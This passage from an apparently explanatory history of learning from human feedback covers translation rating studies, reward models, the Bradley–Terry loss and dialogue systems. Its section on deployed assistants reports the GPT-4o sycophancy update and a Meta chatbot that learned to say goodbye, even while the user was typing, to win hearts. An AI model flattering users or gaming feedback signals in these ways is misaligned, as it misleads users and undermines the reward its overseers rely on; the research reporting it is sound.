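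No data of this kind existed, so the researchers simulated the marks by finding the longest run of words that each translation shared with a hidden reference. On English–Spanish product text, the system started at 32.7 BLEU. Training on its own translations raised it to 35.6 with no feedback, 36.2 with the best sentence-level score, and 38.8 with marked chunks. References would have raised it to 42.6. On German–English news, chunks beat sentence scores by only 0.7 points.

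Leaving a quarter of the correct words unmarked made no difference to BLEU on the Spanish task, but marking incorrect words lowered it. The score fell to 38.1 when 10% of the marks were on incorrect words, and to 35.6, the same as with no feedback, when 50% were. The claim that users would mark chunks more reliably than they give stars remained a guess. Looking back in 2020, Kreutzer and colleagues wrote that research on learning from real users might have to include studies of the interface, because the way people give feedback shapes the reward that the system learns from.

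### Thumbs-up data from deployed assistants

AI assistants now collect far more ratings than eBay's log contained. Random errors average out in that much data, but consistent biases don't, and they have caused most of the recent problems with users' ratings.

The best-known case is an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

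OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that these ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment. The update also changed the use of memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings reward.

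Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its automatic evaluations looked good and the users in a small trial liked it. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up ratings, and a model that has learned to earn approval will be rated well. The company has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when these measures look good.

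Meta published a more controlled experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Users do this about once in a thousand messages. A reward model trained on a million examples predicted which versions of the chatbot would get more hearts, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions. Users who gave a larger share of hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active in the second week. By these measures, hearts are a far better signal than eBay's stars.

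The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this reward model relative to others for helpfulness and safety.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes did so repeatedly while the user was still typing, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. A KL penalty was in place throughout but did not prevent this. Even the 28% increase only raised hearts from 0.10% of messages to about 0.13%, and there was a clear loss of helpfulness.

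In *CharacterFlywheel*, another team at Meta (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems with thumbs-up ratings of the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so a model that predicts their ratings undervalues such questions. They also give a thumbs-up when saying goodbye, which favours flattery, and their ratings reflect how the conversation had been going as well as the last reply. The team decided that models of users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. It used them only to help rank sampled responses for supervised training, and relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators.

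Sincere ratings can also be misleading. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. The share of thumbs-up ratings was above average in conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over personal judgments and decisions to the assistant. The share was well below average where users showed signs of having acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, often with regret. It was above average where they appeared to have adopted false beliefs, since users can't mark down a mistake they haven't noticed. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, so the study shows a correlation and not that users prefer to be misled.

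Comments that users write in the chat contain more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the evidence on them is also mixed. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that training on such comments helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found that comments help models correct their answers, and that language models used as judges often fail to recognise the corrected answer as the better one.

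## The Heidelberg rating study and its learned reward model

The Heidelberg group suspected that the translation system had learned nothing from eBay customers' star ratings because the ratings were unreliable. Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Riezler therefore collected ratings under better conditions and compared two ways of asking for them. They trained a reward model on the ratings and used reinforcement learning to train a translation system against it. This is the closest that translation research came to RLHF before OpenAI. They presented the results in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* at a conference in Melbourne in July 2018, fourteen months before OpenAI's paper.

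### Rating translations one at a time or in pairs

The translations came from two German–English neural systems, one trained on general text and the other also trained on TED talks. Both systems translated the same sentences from TED talks, and the researchers chose 400 for which the two translations were similar in length but, according to an automatic metric, differed greatly in quality.

Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). For the other task, 14 students chose the translation they preferred from each of the 400 pairs, or "no preference". All were fluent in German and English. They saw the German sentence but no reference translation, and their instructions were two sentences long. A quarter of the items appeared twice to test whether each person judged consistently, so the full task was 1,000 ratings or 500 comparisons.

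The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the raters' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For ratings, Dₒ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same translation, and Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the whole collection. Suppose one rater gives three translations 4, 2 and 3, and another gives them 5, 1 and 3. The squared differences are 1, 1 and 0, so Dₒ is 0.67. The average squared difference across all pairs of the six ratings is 4, so α = 1 − 0.67/4 = 0.83. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance agreement, and a negative value means that the raters systematically disagree, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applies Krippendorff's own criteria, under which data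 are reliable from 0.80 upwards and tentatively usable from 0.67.

| | Agreement between raters | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.2308 | 0.4014 |
| Ratings, standardised | 0.2820 | 0.4014 |
| Ratings, standardised, 8 most consistent raters | 0.5059 | 0.5527 |
| Ratings, standardised, most disputed translations removed | 0.3236 | 0.3845 |
| Comparisons | 0.2385 | 0.5085 |
| Comparisons, 5 most consistent raters | 0.3912 | 0.7264 |
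| Comparisons, most disputed pairs removed | 0.3519 | 0.5718 |

Of these figures, only the self-agreement of five selected people reaches 0.67. A value of 0.23 means that the average squared difference between two people's ratings of the same translation was 77% of that between two ratings picked at random. Ratings and comparisons were about equally unreliable. This is somewhat surprising because the researchers had chosen pairs with a large difference in quality, which should have made them easier to compare.

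Standardising corrects for harsh and generous raters by subtracting each person's average rating and dividing by that person's standard deviation. A 4 becomes −0.33 if the rater averages 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6, but +1.5 if the rater averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Standardising raised alpha from 0.23 to 0.28, the only statistically significant difference between the three unfiltered versions. Comparisons can't be standardised this way. A website could standardise ratings only for customers who rate often enough to have a meaningful average.

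People agreed with themselves more when comparing (0.51) than when rating (0.40), but with so few raters the difference was not significant. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler then dropped the raters who contradicted themselves most. Alpha between the remaining raters rose to 0.51 for ratings but only to 0.39 for comparisons, even though the five people left in the comparison task were the most self-consistent. Those five apparently had stable but different preferences, perhaps because they disagreed about which kinds of error were worse. When the researchers instead removed the most disputed items, keeping at least 70% of all items, raters agreed slightly more on comparisons than on ratings.

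The result therefore depends on the filter. The researchers also chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, keeping half of the raters in one task and about a third in the other. The data support the conclusion that the two kinds of judgment were about equally reliable, but the evidence that filtered ratings are more reliable is weaker.

The students found comparing translations slightly easier than rating them. On a scale where 10 means very easy, comparing averaged 5.69 and rating 4.8. Raters had trouble weighing different types of error and judging long sentences with one serious mistake. In one example, the speaker told the audience to find out how they would survive, then said that most players had kept the habits they learned in a game. The translation, "Find out how you would survive," is correct but leaves out half of the text, and its ratings were among the most widely spread.

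Raters found it hard to compare translations that were similar or similarly bad. They all preferred "multicellular communities" to "multi-tent communities", but they disagreed over two translations that both rendered the name of the conductor Esa-Pekka Salonen as "esa-pekka salons". A "no preference" answer also doesn't show whether both translations were good or both were bad.

### A reward model trained on 800 translations

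Reinforcement learning needs scores for translations the students hadn't seen. The reward model takes a German sentence and an English translation and returns one score.

1. It splits both texts into words and pieces of words, and represents each piece by a vector of about 500 numbers, learned beforehand from general text.
2. Two recurrent networks, one for each language, read the sentences forwards and backwards, so that the vector at each position also reflects the surrounding words.
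3. The model joins the German and English vectors position by position. It then applies 700 filters, each of which looks for a pattern in a run of 2 to 15 positions.
4. It keeps the strongest response of each filter and combines the 700 values into the predicted reward.

To learn from ratings, the researchers standardised them for each rater, averaged them for each translation, and rescaled the averages to lie between 0 and 1. Training then minimised the squared error:

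L = (1/n) Σᵢ (r(yᵢ) − r̂(yᵢ))²

where r(yᵢ) is the average human rating of translation yᵢ and r̂(yᵢ) is the prediction.

#### The Bradley–Terry loss

Comparisons don't give the model a number to predict. The researchers took their solution from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who had trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between short video clips. It uses a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which the difference between two rewards determines how often people prefer one output to the other:

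P̂(y¹ preferred to y²) = exp r̂(y¹) / (exp r̂(y¹) + exp r̂(y²))

Suppose the reward model gives one translation 1.0 and the other 0.0. The predicted share of people who prefer the higher-scored translation is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.73, or 73%. Rewards of 11.0 and 10.0 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the difference in points predicts how often one player beats the other.

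Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions match the choices. If Q is the share of raters who preferred y¹, the loss for one pair is

L = −[Q · log P̂ + (1 − Q) · log(1 − P̂)]

and its slope with respect to the difference in rewards is P̂ − Q. If 80% of the raters chose the better translation, the slope is 0.73 − 0.80 = −0.07, and training widens the gap. The loss is lowest when the gap reaches log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If everyone chose the same translation, no finite gap would be large enough. The 2017 version avoids this by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time, which keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%. The Heidelberg formula has no such allowance.

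#### Mostly simulated training data

A network of this size would quickly memorise 800 translations, so the researchers added auxiliary examples from general text that already had reference translations. The general system produced nine translations for each of 10,000 sentences, and the researchers scored all 90,000 with sentence-level BLEU. Four out of five training batches used these simulated scores, and the rest used the human judgments.

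They tested the reward models on 1,314 other translations of TED talks by comparing the predicted rewards with each translation's edit rate against a reference. A good model's rewards should have a strong negative correlation with the edit rates, since better translations need fewer corrections.

| Training data from TED talks | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated with BLEU | −0.257 | −0.131 |
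| Human | −0.219 | −0.131 |
| Human, most consistent raters | −0.234 | −0.126 |

All of these correlations are weak. Squaring −0.219 gives about 0.05, so the model trained on human ratings accounted for about 5% of the variation in how the translations ranked. The test also measures agreement with a reference translation rather than with human judgments, so a model that had learned the students' preferences could still score poorly.

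Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler conclude that ratings are more useful than comparisons for estimating translation quality. The ratings did produce better reward models, but the rating model had 800 examples and the comparison model only 400. Simulated comparisons performed as poorly as human ones, so human inconsistency can't be the main problem, and the researchers suspect overfitting.

The way they simulated preferences may have contributed. They used the two translations' BLEU scores as rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. With BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula can never give a preference above 73%, and a sizeable difference of 0.2 gives only 55%. If the auxiliary comparisons used the same formula, most of the training data taught the model to give the two translations nearly equal rewards, although matching a unanimous human choice required a much larger gap.

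### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

The researchers wanted to improve the general German–English system, which had been trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs. It scored 27.0 BLEU on TED talks, and training on TED references would have raised that by up to 7 points. They instead trained it on the reward model's scores, using REINFORCE with an average-reward baseline. The system sampled five translations of each German sentence, and the reward model scored them all.

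To avoid strange text that the reward model could not score reliably, the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They divided the decoder's scores by 0.5 before converting them to probabilities. This is equivalent to squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to one. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three words become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the system samples unlikely words less often.

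Sampling at low temperature serves a similar purpose to the KL penalty in RLHF, but it is weaker. It favors outputs that are probable under the current system, which changes during training, and nothing in the objective kept that system close to the original. A low learning rate limited the drift, as did stopping training when results on held-out data were best.

| Training | Source of the reward | BLEU on TED talks |
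|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.0 |
| Offline, on logged translations | Human ratings | 27.5 |
| Offline, on logged translations | Simulated ratings | 27.5 |
| Against a reward model | Human comparisons | 27.8 |
| Against a reward model | Simulated comparisons | 27.8 |
| Against a reward model | Human ratings | 28.1 |
| Against a reward model | Human ratings, most consistent raters | 28.1 |
| Against a reward model | Simulated ratings | 28.2 |
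| Direct | Unlimited simulated scores | 32.5 |

The reward model trained on human ratings raised BLEU by 1.1 points, about twice the gain from the logged ratings alone. It did so because it could score new translations, whereas offline learning could only make logged translations more or less likely. A gain from explicit human ratings was an important result after the failure at eBay. Human ratings also worked almost as well as simulated ones, so the students' inconsistency did little harm. The gap was much larger between a reward model trained on simulated scores, which reached 28.2 BLEU, and unlimited access to the scores themselves, which reached 32.5, so the reward model's weakness was a bigger obstacle than the raters' inconsistency.

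#### How many ratings it took

The dataset has only 800 translations, which the researchers describe as tiny by the standards of translation. But their conference poster mentions about 15 ratings for each one, so the students gave roughly 16,000 ratings, counting repeated items.

Averaging so many ratings produces a much more reliable score than any single rater could. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard one, estimates the reliability of an average of k raters as kα / (1 + (k − 1)α). With 16 raters and an alpha of 0.28, the result is 0.86. Keeping only the eight most consistent raters raises this only to 0.89, which would explain why the filter did not improve the translations. For comparisons, dropping from 14 raters to five lowers the estimate from 0.81 to 0.76, and the filtered reward model was slightly worse.

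*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) found the same effect. Single grades had an alpha of 0.57, below Krippendorff's threshold, while the average of several annotators' grades had a reliability of 0.80 on a related measure. However, a translation in everyday use may get only one rating, as most titles did at eBay. The 2018 study shows that a system can learn from carefully averaged ratings by recruited students, but it doesn't test learning from the single ratings that bandit feedback would normally provide.

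#### What the BLEU gain leaves open

It isn't clear how much of the 1.1-point gain came from the human ratings. The reward model learned mostly from the 90,000 simulated scores, which measured roughly what BLEU measures. A model trained on those scores alone might have produced part of the gain, but the researchers did not report results for one. It is also unclear how much of the difference between the rating and comparison models came from the type of human feedback, since their auxiliary data differed too.

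The study used students' ratings to train the reward model but evaluated the final translations only with BLEU and two other automatic metrics, all of which compare translations with references. If the system had learned to write more natural English that differed from the reference, BLEU might not have shown the improvement. It also might not have shown that a system had learned to get high scores from the reward model with fluent but inaccurate sentences. The obvious test would have been to ask the original raters whether the translations from before or after training were better. OpenAI ran tests of this kind in 2019, and they revealed both successes and problems that automatic scores did not.

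The researchers also used reference translations of held-out TED talks to choose the learning rate, the temperature and when to stop training. A company without references would have had to make these choices differently.

### Whether to ask for ratings or comparisons

OpenAI used comparisons instead of ratings. Christiano and colleagues had reported that people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and that they were equally useful for learning what people prefer. Ziegler and colleagues first tried ratings from 1 to 10 for language, but gave them up. In a footnote, they explained that people found it hard to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and that comparisons had been almost as useful in synthetic tests.

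The appendix gives more practical reasons for abandoning ratings. Good labellers often used the scale differently, so their scores needed normalising. When most scores were 7 or 8, a careless worker could pass the quality checks by always giving one of those numbers. Scores also drifted during training because labellers adjusted to the improving text. The Heidelberg researchers could standardise their ratings, and because their set of translations was fixed, their raters had no improving text to adjust to. But drift is a serious problem for anyone who collects ratings while the model learns. OpenAI published no agreement figures for its abandoned ratings, so nobody else can check how unreliable they were.

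In 2020 Kreutzer and colleagues complained of "blanket statements" about the advantages of comparisons, citing their own filtered figures of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons. They also wrote that OpenAI had not evaluated how reliable its comparisons were, which was wrong. The 2019 paper reports how often people agreed, and so does its follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). Kreutzer and colleagues cited both papers. The last column of the table rescales the published percentages so that 0 is random choice and 1 is perfect agreement, which makes them roughly comparable with alpha.

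| Study and task | Who agreed | Agreement | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, best of four, positive text | Two labellers | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Author and labeller | 44% | 0.25 |
| | Two authors | 62% | 0.49 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, best of four, summaries | Two labellers | 46% | 0.28 |
| | Author and labeller | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Two authors | 61% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, better of two summaries | Researcher and labeller | 77% | 0.54 |
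| | Two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |

(The main text of the 2019 paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labellers, while its appendix gives them for pairs of labellers. The table follows the appendix.)

A narrower objection holds up. OpenAI's 2019 paper did not measure ratings and comparisons side by side, as the Heidelberg group did, and it gives no figures for how often labellers agreed with themselves. Its evidence that comparisons were better was the experience of the people running the project, which deserves some weight but is not a measurement.

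The figures also suggest that the format mattered less than the raters. OpenAI's labellers in 2019 agreed with each other about as poorly as the Heidelberg students. For the 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback, and the labellers came to agree with the researchers as much as the researchers agreed with each other. Their task was also easier, since they chose between two summaries, whereas the 2019 labellers picked the best of four. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons for model training, but used a seven-point scale to measure how good a summary was.

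#### Later tests of reliability

The closest thing to a repeat of the Heidelberg comparison is a Google study by Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. The same three professional translators judged each translation in three ways: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking the errors in two translations side by side, and simply choosing the better of two. The researchers converted the results into verdicts on which translation was better and computed alpha.

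| Format | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked in one translation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Errors marked in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The first two rows are close to the 2018 values of 0.23 and 0.24, although the raters were now professionals and judged single translations by listing errors instead of giving stars. The researchers had deliberately paired systems of similar quality, which made it harder to choose between translations. Seeing two translations together helped most when people also had to mark the errors. For Chinese–English, translators marked an error that occurred in both translations the same way 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time when they saw them together. For translation, the evidence supports neither the belief that a simple comparison is much more reliable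 than a single judgment nor the opposite claim made in 2020.

Other tasks can give different results. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) studied judgments of visual appeal and found that people agreed more when comparing than when rating. The correlation between one person's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. Raters used the five-point scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.3 to 3.7, and the share of their scores that were ones or fives ranged from 10% to 81%. Standardising the scores would reduce these differences, but the study found comparisons better for agreement on rankings, which don't change when a rater is consistently harsh or generous.

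Agreement figures from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the measure. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, pairs of annotators made the same choice between two answers 72% of the time. This can't be compared directly with the alpha of 0.57 for grades, because alpha corrects for chance. With a correction for chance, the 72% becomes 0.42. The lower figure doesn't prove that the grades were better, since alpha gives partial credit for near misses, which aren't possible in a choice between two answers.

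#### People who contradict themselves

The Heidelberg study had raters judge some items more than once, which is still unusual. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that the more widely used RLHF datasets rarely include repeat ratings of the same output by the same person. In one dataset that does include them, an annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. This is an extreme example, because the researchers were looking for contradictions.

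Comparisons don't solve this problem. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to repeat 75 choices between two chatbot responses, and they chose the same one 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called a response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The samples are small, but the results match what the Heidelberg students reported about pairs of similar quality.

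Dropping inconsistent people, as the Heidelberg researchers did, can also change which views the data reflect. In a dataset of judgments about harmful requests, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests. The filter therefore removed a more lenient point of view along with the noise. It is still unclear whether such filtering improves a reward model, but the 2018 study offers slight evidence that it may not help much when many people have rated each item.

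#### What a comparison leaves out

Even a reliable comparison doesn't record how much better one output is than the other. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 points. Another improves the other two answers by 0.2 points each. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, although the first is far more useful. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always pick the best model, however many it collects.

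The Bradley–Terry formula estimates how much better one output is than another from how often people choose it. If 95% of people prefer one translation in a pair, the formula gives a larger gap than if 60% do. But almost everyone will reject an obvious spelling mistake as well as dangerous medical advice, so the formula treats the two as equally serious. Whitfill and Slocum add that most datasets contain only one judgment of each pair, which is too few to estimate a frequency. The Heidelberg study had 14 judgments of each pair, so its data suited the formula better than most.

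They propose asking people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, so each comparison comes with an amount. The reward model then learns with a squared-error loss, (r̂(y′) − r̂(y) − w)², where w is the amount, much as the Heidelberg model learned from ratings. They collected about 25,000 of these judgments from five labellers, who said that naming an amount took only 6–10% longer than choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less error than a model trained on choices alone. That test favours the first model, since only it had learned from amounts, but its responses also scored higher on separate benchmarks. The payments were hypothetical, so people had no financial reason to answer carefully.

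In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) suggest collecting both ratings and comparisons. They note that most published work favours comparisons, and they know of only one paper that argues for ratings, which is not the Heidelberg study. In their simulations, a mixture ranked the best items more accurately than either kind alone for the same budget. Cheap ratings identified the promising items, and comparisons then separated those with identical top marks, like the many five-star titles in eBay's log.

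## Dialogue systems trained on user ratings and teacher comments

Dialogue researchers trained systems on live users' judgments several years before the Heidelberg group collected its first human ratings. Most of these systems helped people find something, such as a restaurant, by telephone. They chose from a short list of actions. The MIT chatbots of 2019 instead wrote open-ended conversation and learned from signals in users' replies.

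An early example is NJFun, which told callers about things to do in New Jersey. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, let the system learn when to ask an open question instead of a specific one, and when to confirm what it had heard. Even these choices, made at different points in a call, allowed 2^42 policies. Callers ended by rating the call "good", "so-so" or "bad", but NJFun learned from a reward for completing the task.

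### Choosing an action or writing a sentence

A telephone system of this kind handles each turn in five steps.

1. A speech recogniser converts the caller's speech to text.
2. A decoder reduces the text to its meaning, such as "food: European".
3. A tracker updates the probabilities of what the caller might want.
4. The policy picks an action, such as asking for the price range.
5. A template turns the action into a sentence.

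Reinforcement learning changes only the fourth step. The system in the main Cambridge study had 20 actions, while the MIT chatbots picked every word from a vocabulary of 20,000. A system with 20 actions can try each one many times in a few hundred calls. Its sentences come from templates, so it can't learn to produce gibberish and has little need for a KL penalty. It can still pick the wrong action, such as giving a pub's phone number to a caller who asked whether children are allowed.

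Some open-ended chatbots also learned to choose replies rather than write them. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes a system entered in a competition for Amazon's Alexa. Its policy chose between replies from other programs, of which there were 22 according to *The Bottleneck Simulator* (2018). Crowd workers gave candidate replies 199,678 ratings from 1 to 5. They tended to overrate bland replies that would fit almost any conversation, so the researchers lowered many of those ratings. A policy trained on the adjusted ratings chose far better than chance, but about 46% of its choices were still poor or very poor. The team also trained what it called a reward model to predict the score that Alexa users gave at the end of a conversation.

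### Callers who press 1 or 0

Researchers usually trained telephone dialogue systems on simulated callers, because standard algorithms needed around 100,000 dialogues. In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (2011), Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues trained a system on real callers. The system, at Cambridge University, gave information about local restaurants, pubs and bars, and chose from 11 actions. Crowd workers phoned it with assigned tasks, such as finding a pub that allows children and has a television, and getting its address, phone number and postcode. At the end of each call, they pressed 1 if they thought they had succeeded and 0 if not. The reward was 20 for success and 0 for failure, minus the number of turns.

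The learning algorithm, GP-SARSA, estimates the total future reward of each action with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar situations have similar values. One call therefore provides evidence about many situations. The method also measures how uncertain each estimate is. To choose an action, the system draws a random value from each action's range of plausible values and takes the action with the highest draw. This way, it keeps trying actions that might be best but rarely tries those that are probably worse.

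The system started from random behaviour and, after only 680 calls, performed about as well as one trained on simulated callers. But when the researchers continued to 2,960 calls, the callers' ratings no longer reflected whether the system had completed the task.

| | Random policy | Policy learning from callers | Policy trained on simulated callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers reporting success | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
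| Tasks fully completed | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Success reported after an incomplete task | 26% | 57% | 68% |

Callers became more lenient as the system behaved more sensibly. Many of them probably forgot part of the task, and a caller who never asks for the postcode won't notice that it is missing. In simulation, giving the system the wrong reward 30% of the time did much more damage than having it misunderstand the caller up to half of the time.

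The 2011 system learned directly from human judgments of its behaviour, without a reward model. Gašić and colleagues suggested that a reward model could compensate for unreliable ratings, or that researchers could infer callers' satisfaction from their emotions, which is close to what MIT later tried. In *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (2013), Gašić, Breslin and colleagues used a simpler remedy and discarded calls where the rating disagreed with the actual outcome. This works only if researchers know what the caller wanted, which they don't when real customers call.

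### When to ask the caller

In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016), Su, Gašić and colleagues trained a reward model on callers' ratings while the dialogue policy was learning from that model. The system covered about 150 restaurants in Cambridge.

The reward model evaluates whole dialogues, which vary in length, so it needs a representation of fixed size. The system describes each turn with 74 numbers, which cover what the caller probably said and wants, the system's action and the position in the call. A recurrent network processes the turns forwards and backwards and produces 64 numbers for each, and the average over all turns represents the dialogue. The researchers trained this network beforehand, without using ratings, on 8,565 dialogues by having a second network reconstruct the original turns from the average.

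The reward model is another Gaussian process. It predicts success for dialogues that resemble those callers have rated as successful. The similarity of two dialogues d and d′ is

k(d, d′) = p² · exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²) + σₙ²

where ‖d − d′‖ is the distance between their representations, l sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and p sets the overall scale. The last term allows for careless ratings, so that one odd rating doesn't force the model to change its mind about every similar dialogue. For a new dialogue, the process produces a score with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and converts it into a probability:

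P(success) = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The system asks the caller only if this probability lies between 0.15 and 0.85. Suppose μ is 1.5. If callers have rated many similar dialogues, σ might be 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.91, and the system doesn't ask. If the dialogue is unlike any earlier one, σ might be 2. The probability is then 0.75, so it asks.

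The policy and the reward model learn together from the first call. (The range for asking is wider at first and narrows over 50 calls.)

1. The system finishes a call and computes the dialogue's representation.
2. The reward model predicts the probability of success.
3. If the prediction is uncertain, the system asks whether the caller found everything, and the reward model learns from the answer. Otherwise the prediction stands in for the answer.
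4. The policy receives 20 for success or 0 for failure, minus one point per turn, and GP-SARSA updates it.

Su and colleagues compared this with three other sources of reward and trained three policies with each. The table shows the percentage of crowd workers who reported success.

| Source of the reward | Calls 400–500 | Calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Callers' ratings, only where they matched the outcome | 85.0 | not tested |
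| Network trained on simulated calls | 89.0 | not tested |
| All callers' ratings | 90.7 | 87.1 |
| Reward model that asks when uncertain | 91.7 | 90.9 |

The last three methods were about equal after 500 calls, but with more training the reward model was significantly better than using every rating. It asked only about 150 callers per policy for a rating, fewer than one in five. The researchers attribute its advantage to its allowance for inconsistent ratings. However, the results are based on callers' ratings, which the 2011 study had shown can be generous.

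In the calls where the system didn't ask, the reward model's predictions matched the callers' ratings 95% of the time. Predicting success every time would already have been right for 90% of those calls. The model predicted success for nearly half of the 204 failed calls, and the policy received 20 points for each of them.

Two years before the Heidelberg reward model, this system combined human judgments of its own outputs, a reward model and reinforcement learning. Of the five parts of RLHF, it lacked only a pretrained generator and a penalty for drift. It requested human judgments when its reward model was uncertain, which partly served the purpose of such a penalty by keeping the policy from relying on the reward model's predictions about unfamiliar dialogues. Christiano and colleagues also used uncertainty to choose which video clips people should compare, but this made the results worse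 on some tasks.

Su and colleagues accepted that people are better at relative judgments than at absolute scores, but thought it too costly to have users rank pairs of dialogues. Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012), in *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*, had already estimated a reward function from preferences between dialogues, although they calculated the preferences from ratings. Christiano and colleagues cite this study as earlier work on learning from human ratings or rankings, so the work that led to RLHF had at least some contact with dialogue research.

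### Comments from a teacher

In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016), Li, Miller and colleagues at Facebook compared three ways for a bot to learn from a teacher's feedback. The bot answered questions about short stories and films by picking from a list of candidate answers. The teacher then gave it a written comment, a reward of 1 if the answer was correct, or both. A comment might say only that the answer was wrong, or it might contain more information than a rating by also giving the right answer, such as "Timothy Dalton".

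- **Reward-based imitation** trains the bot to repeat answers that earned a reward and ignores the rest. The bot explores by sometimes answering at random.
- **REINFORCE**, with a learned baseline, also makes unrewarded answers less likely.
- **Forward prediction** uses no rewards and trains the bot to predict the teacher's comment.

It isn't obvious why predicting comments should improve answers. The network gives each candidate answer i a probability pᵢ and combines the candidates' vectors yᵢ as follows:

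o = Σᵢ pᵢ · (yᵢ + β · [i = a])

Here a is the bot's answer, the bracket is 1 for that answer and 0 for all others, and β is a learned marker. The network predicts the comment from o and the question. The marker is multiplied by the probability the network gives the bot's answer, so it is stronger when that probability is higher. The network can therefore predict praise and corrections better if it gives correct answers high probabilities.

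With a simulated teacher, reward-based imitation and REINFORCE worked about equally well. Forward prediction learned faster but was unstable. In one test, its accuracy fell from 100% in the third round to 30% in the fourth. This happened because a bot that is nearly always right receives almost only praise, so it learns to predict the same comment whatever it is asked. Balancing the kinds of comment in the training data prevented these drops in accuracy.

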